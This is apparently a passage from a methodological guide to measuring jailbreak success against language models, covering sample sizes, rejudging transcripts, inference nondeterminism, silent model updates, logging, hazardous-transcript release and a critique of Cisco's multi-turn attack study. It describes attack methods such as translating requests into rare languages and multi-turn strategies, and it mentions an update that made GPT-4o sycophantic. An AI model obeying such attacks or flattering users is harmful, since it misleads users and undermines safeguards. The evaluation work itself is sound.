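The last column assumes 500 runs on each target. For a claim about new goals, more goals are clearly better than more repeats. For a claim about the exact goals tested, only the total number of runs matters. The comparison between A and B barely depends on how the runs are divided between goals and repeats, because B is safer by a similar amount on every goal. If an update had completely blocked attacks on some goals and left others unchanged, using only 20 goals would be much riskier.

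Goals are rarely free, since someone has to write each one, check that it is clearly harmful and perhaps prepare a scoring rubric. If a new goal costs *g* and one run costs *r*, the total cost is n × (g + m × r). Minimizing the variance for a fixed total gives the best number of runs per goal:

```
best m = √( (g/r) × (W/B) )
```

In the example, W/B = 0.15/0.09 = 1.67. If preparing a goal costs as much as ten runs, the best number of runs per goal, *m*, is √16.7, or about 4. With a budget equal to the cost of 2,000 runs, the tester could afford 142 goals with four runs each, for a standard error of 3.0 points. One run on each of 181 goals would give 3.6 points, and ten runs on each of 100 goals would give 3.2, so a rough estimate of the best *m* is good enough.

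The tester can then plan the test in six steps:

1. Decide whether the claim is about the exact goals, new goals of the same kind, or a difference between two targets, and write down the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Run a pilot on about 30 goals, with four or five runs on each and a new random seed for every run.
3. Estimate W by calculating p(1 − p) × m/(m − 1) for each goal from its observed rate *p*, then averaging. Estimate B as the variance of the observed rates minus W/m, since part of their spread is only chance. For a comparison, use the variance of the goal-by-goal differences in place of the variance of the rates, and the sum of the two targets' W values in place of W.
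4. Calculate the best *m*, round it to a whole number of at least 1, and spend the rest of the budget on goals. If B comes out at zero or below, the pilot was too small to measure it, and five runs per goal is a reasonable choice. For a claim about the exact goals, the list is already fixed, so all the money goes into repeats.
5. Check whether the planned test can detect the difference from step 1. To detect it 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be at least 2.8 standard errors. In the example with targets A and B, one run on each of 159 goals would reliably detect only differences of 12 points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference would take 942 goals with one run each, or 195 goals with five.
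6. If the budget is too small for that, choose a larger difference or a narrower claim before the main test begins. Then fix the number of goals and runs, and complete them all, because a tester who stops as soon as the result looks significant will find differences that do not exist far more than 5% of the time.

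## Recording and reporting a result that others can check

Once the planned runs are complete, someone else should be able to check the result. They can do this in three ways, each of which needs different records.

| Check | What the checker does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rejudging | Scores the same transcripts again | The full transcripts and the judge's instructions |
| Rerunning | Repeats the protocol with new conversations and compares the success rates | A complete protocol and access to the same target |
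| Exact recreation | Tries to produce the same dialogue word for word | The same weights, software, hardware and random seeds |

Rejudging requires the fewest resources and can change a result completely. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into less common languages, using 50 requests on each of three models. A search for refusal phrases counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes, while a Qwen3 judge with the StrongREJECT criteria counted 4. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking every new judge against existing ones in this way.

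Rejudging works only if the records are exact. The study by Nguyen and colleagues grew out of a thesis that does not fully specify which replies each judge received. The thesis also omits a rescaling step from its scoring equation. The judge rates how specific and how convincing a reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the published method converts these ratings to a 0-to-1 scale, averages them, and counts a score above 0.5 as a success. Anyone who averaged the raw ratings and kept that threshold would count every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, because the lowest possible average is 1.

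A rerun tests more of the method, but a failed rerun is harder to interpret. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published success rates when they prepared attacks for the MLCommons benchmark. They point to differences in models, evaluation settings and thresholds for success. The two rates can also differ by chance, so the checker should compare them using the intervals from the previous section.

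### Why the same dialogue rarely comes back

Even at temperature zero, most servers do not give identical replies to identical inputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition affects the rounding:

```
(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1
```

A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the program divides long sums between processor cores, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. This changes the results very slightly, but enough to decide near-ties between tokens, as in the repeated prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed sent to Vicuna-7B. Users cannot see or control how busy the server is, so the replies look random to them.

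The AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) by asking the model Qwen3-235B one harmless question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times, so two runs would match less than 8% of the time. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

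A fixed random seed does not guarantee the same output in every run, because it fixes only the random number used to pick each token. Suppose that number is 0.5, and the program picks token A whenever the number is below A's probability. If A's probability is 0.5001 in one run and 0.4999 in the next, the program picks A in the first run and another token in the second, even though the random number is the same.

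Testers who run the model on their own hardware can use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this software, all 1,000 replies in the experiment were identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar system with an average slowdown of about 34%. That system also accepts a seed for each request, which makes replies above temperature zero repeatable. Changing the processor type or software version can still change the output. In a live multi-turn test, the attacker and any judge that steers it must also be repeatable, so a single hosted model among them prevents exact recreation.

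Different wording in a response usually leaves the verdict unchanged. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) sent the same single prompts to three small models under different batch conditions. An automatic scorer's verdict changed on 0.51% of the safety prompts. But when Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidate cases by hand, only 17 were real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Many of the others were reworded refusals that the scorer had misread. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the unstable cases, the label changed in 22 of them on standard software and in none on software whose output doesn't depend on batch size.

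Other tests may be much less stable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusals flipped between runs at a mean rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Recreating a run exactly helps find software faults, but it is the wrong standard for a success rate, because a repeatable run is still only one sample of what the attacker and target might have done.

### When the target changes under the same name

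For a rerun to check a result, the target must also still be the same system. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with users, then withdrew it within four days, all without changing the model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, use this case to show why a model name does not identify what someone tested. The provider can change the weights, system prompt, filters or server software and keep the same name.

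A dated version name identifies the tested configuration less precisely than it seems to. OpenAI's older interface returns a code called a system fingerprint, which is supposed to identify the configuration that served a request. Between March and May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt 69,600 times, split equally among six OpenAI model names, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. The four dated versions each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. Even for the most stable version, the most common fingerprint was returned for only 18.8% of requests.

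A new fingerprint does not prove that the model behaves differently. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored behaviour more directly by sending a single letter to 189 hosted models every hour and recording the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, but none among OpenAI's 19 models. These included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later recorded 129 fingerprints. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that many fingerprints reflect ordinary differences between servers. However, Chauvin and colleagues set a high threshold for reporting a change, and their method would miss a new filter that blocks replies after the model has written them.

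Their results imply an average of 0.86 suspected changes per hosted model per year. At that rate, a model would have about a 7% chance of changing during a month-long test. Two providers said they could not share details about the suspected changes, and two others did not reply. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with openly available weights, so a tester who needs a fixed target should download the weights and run them privately.

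For a hosted target, the tester can replay a small set of stored conversations at the start, middle and end of the test. A shift in the results larger than chance would suggest that the target has changed. If the goals are run in random order, the tester can compare the success rates before and after the shift. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring with their method for detecting such changes would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but the method works only if the provider returns token probabilities.

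Publishing a test can also change the model being tested. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that after a set of attack prompts was released, the success rate of one single-prompt attack on GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. Once a provider retires a model version, outsiders can no longer rerun the test on it and can only rejudge the stored transcripts.

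### What to log for each query

Owiredu-Ashley's ADVERSA program is a good starting point. For every round, Owiredu-Ashley logged the attacker's message, the target's reply, each judge's score and reasoning, the combined score and the largest disagreement between judges. The log also marked attacker refusals and cases where a model judged its own reply. A fuller log would contain these fields:

| Group | Fields to record |
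|---|---|
| Position | Goal, attempt, turn and query numbers; the earlier query that this one continues from; date and time |
| Target | Requested model name, returned version and fingerprint, provider, system prompt, tools |
| Settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, seed, reasoning mode, length limit |
| Input | The full history exactly as the program sent it |
| Output | The complete reply, including replies that the program later discards, and any filter notice or technical error |
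| Attacker | Model version, instructions and raw output, including refusals |
| Judge | Model version, exact input, raw output, threshold and verdict |
| Control | The decision to continue, retry, restart or stop, and the reason |
| Cost | Tokens and price for the target, attacker and judge separately |

The link to an earlier query is easy to forget, but without it nobody can reconstruct the retries. In the inflation example from the first section, the log would look like this:

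| Query | Continues from | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty history | Score 1 | Continue |
| 2 | Query 1 | Refusal | Retry |
| 3 | Query 1 | Score 3 | Continue |
| 4 | Query 3 | Score 5 | Stop, success |

Following the links back from query 4 gives the final three-turn conversation. Query 2 is the discarded branch, which a saved chat transcript would not show.

The program should store raw outputs even when it fails to read them. In 2 of about 336 judge calls, Owiredu-Ashley's program received an incomplete answer from Gemini. It recovered both scores but lost the reasoning. The record should also identify the models used to develop the attack, because a target may be unusually vulnerable to attacks optimized against it. Maple and colleagues plan to exclude targets that were used to develop an attack from the next version of their benchmark. They will match models by their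 exact weights, because one model can have several names.

### Publishing when the transcripts are hazardous

A successful transcript may contain the very instructions that the test was meant to keep from attackers. But if the tester publishes only a percentage, nobody can check it. Partial releases allow some of the checks:

| Release | What outsiders can check | What they still can't check |
|---|---|---|
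| Verdicts and query counts for every attempt, with codes in place of goals | Success rates, intervals, query curves and paired comparisons | Whether the verdicts are right |
| Logs with the harmful details removed | Retries, attacker refusals, stop reasons and many failed attacks | Most successes, because the judge's evidence is missing |
| Full transcripts for approved reviewers | The verdicts, by rejudging them | Anything, unless they are among the reviewers |

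Owiredu-Ashley combined these approaches. The public release includes code, conversation logs, scores and the judges' reasoning, but not the attack prompts or two of the five goal descriptions. Researchers can request the full material. A tester who follows this example should read the judges' reasoning before releasing it, since a judge may quote the dangerous part of a reply to justify its score.

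Controlled access is more convincing if the tester also publishes a cryptographic hash of the full log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Reviewers can then confirm they received the original transcripts. They could also rejudge a random sample and publish how often they agreed with the original verdicts, which would give the public some evidence of how reliable the judge is without revealing any harmful text.

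### A compact reporting form

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists what a multi-turn result should state, including the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker can see hidden signals from the target's safety system, whether the history resets between trials, and whether success means one harmful reply or the completion of a harmful task. The form below combines these recommendations with the checks from earlier sections.

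| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Goals | Types of harm, number of goals, source, selection and possible contamination |
| Target | Exact version, test dates, system prompt, settings, tools and known filters |
| Attacker | Model and method, replay or live, what it can see, refusals, and results on a control target |
| Budget | Limits on turns, retries, attempts and queries, and whether the history resets |
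| Success | One reply or the whole task, final reply or any turn, and the stopping rule |
| Judge | Version, instructions, and true and false positive rates for whole conversations |
| Result | Successes and total goals, single-attempt and any-of-K rates, and the query curve |
| Uncertainty | Runs per goal, interval method and the unit it treats as independent |
| Baselines | Plain requests with the same number of queries, and refusals of harmless requests |
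| Independence | Who ran and paid for the test, their interests, and what others can inspect |

The form should record refusals of harmless requests, because a target that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Ulurmak and Kurban also recommend recording whether the result still held after the provider updated the model. For closed systems, where some entries will remain unknown, they advise testers to make a narrower claim rather than guess.

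### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

In *Proprietary Problems*, a May 2026 report for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%.

| Item | Entry for the multi-turn test |
|---|---|
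| Goals | Prompts chosen partly because they had high success rates |
| Target | Models without the filters and system prompts of finished products; no test dates |
| Attacker | Adapts across turns and uses five main strategies; model not named |
| Budget | Limits on turns, retries and queries not stated |
| Success | Attacker achieved the objective, according to labels already in Cisco's data |
| Judge | Not described, no error rates, and no second check of the labels |
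| Result | Share of attacks that succeeded, from 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations |
| Uncertainty | Approximate 95% intervals that treat each attack as independent |
| Baselines | 2,006 single-message prompts per model; no matched number of queries |
| Independence | Cisco sells AI security products |

Conley and Chang report percentages of attacks, an unusual unit, rather than of goals or conversations. Each model faced roughly 466 attacks in 97 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. They define an attack as an interactive attempt but do not explain how several fit into one conversation. Since there are five main strategies, each conversation may be a scenario that the attacker tried with each strategy in turn, but this is a guess.

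The margin of error on GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate of 24.68% depends on how strongly attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Treating the 466 attacks as independent gives a margin of about ±4 points. If all the attacks in a conversation tended to share the same outcome, the margin would be closer to ±9 points. The true margin is probably somewhere in between.

The largest differences are too big to be chance under either assumption. Grok 4.1 Fast had a multi-turn rate of 88.30% with its reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. Even if each setting had only 97 independent results, the margin of error on this 45-point difference would be about ±12 points. The reasoning setting therefore probably made a large difference in this test, unless the judge made very different errors on the two kinds of replies. Gemini 3 Pro's 73.35% is also clearly higher than Claude Opus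 4.5's 11.16%.

The order of the safer models is much less certain. Six of them, from Anthropic and OpenAI, had rates between 11.16% and 13.53%. The margin of error on the difference between any two of them is at least ±4 points, so the test does not show which of the six is safest.

Conley and Chang conclude that every model has some remaining weakness to multi-turn attacks. This is plausible, but the lowest attack success rate, 7.89% for Amazon Nova 2 Lite, depends on the judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly marks 8% of failed attacks as successes would produce about the same figure for a model that resisted every attack. One transcript confirmed as a successful jailbreak would be enough to show that Nova 2 Lite has such a weakness.

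The report also does not show how much the conversation itself contributed to the higher success rate of multi-turn attacks. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with single messages to 24.68% with multi-turn attacks. If all the prompts were equally hard, ten independent single messages, each with a 2.74% chance of success, would succeed at least once 24% of the time. Repeated attempts could therefore explain most of the rise or very little of it, depending on how many queries each attack used and how much the prompts differed in difficulty.

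The three Amazon Nova models showed the opposite pattern, with multi-turn rates 26 to 35 points below their single-message rates. If both tests had used the same goals and judging method, a good multi-turn attacker could have at least matched the single-message rate by opening with the messages that worked. The lower rates suggest that the tests used different material or that the multi-turn attacker missed attacks that worked. The gap between a model's two rates therefore depends on the choice of attacks as well as the number of turns.

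Conley and Chang also emphasize that, within each strategy, the highest and lowest rates among the models were 80 to 89 points apart. These gaps do not show that a model's ranking depends on the strategy, because the overall multi-turn rates were already 80 points apart, and with only about 93 attacks per model in each strategy, chance would widen some of the gaps. The results for types of harm are weaker evidence, since most categories had five attacks per model, and Conley and Chang warn against using these results to compare individual models.

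In a post about the report, Cisco argues that companies need protection outside the model, such as filters and monitoring, and says the findings are meant to inform its own product, Cisco AI Defense. This commercial interest is a good reason to ask for the missing details about the attacker and judge, though it does not make the figures wrong.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model that describes the model and the safety tests they ran on it. Ulurmak and Kurban treat these cards as reliable accounts of the developer's stated protocol, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another. They also say that academic researchers have more reason to report attacks that work, while developers may emphasize defences they have tested and leave out attacks they never ran.

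Public evidence about repeated attacks is particularly scarce. Ulurmak and Kurban searched system cards, safety reports and independent tests of ten models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3. They found published success rates for single attempts on seven of the models, but rates for 100 attempts on only two, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They estimated the missing rates.

Conley and Chang propose that developers publish multi-turn success rates for each attack strategy with every release and document how settings such as reasoning mode affect safety. The Grok result supports the second proposal, because a system card based on tests in only one mode could be badly misleading about the other. Results by strategy would help developers find weaknesses, but only if each strategy had enough attacks for a useful confidence interval.

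Figures from different publishers are still hard to compare, even for one company's models. Gray Swan's November 2026 figure of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse is far below Cisco's 24.68% for the older GPT-5.4, but the two tests used different goals and counted results in different units. To measure the improvement, someone would have to run both models under one protocol while both are still available.
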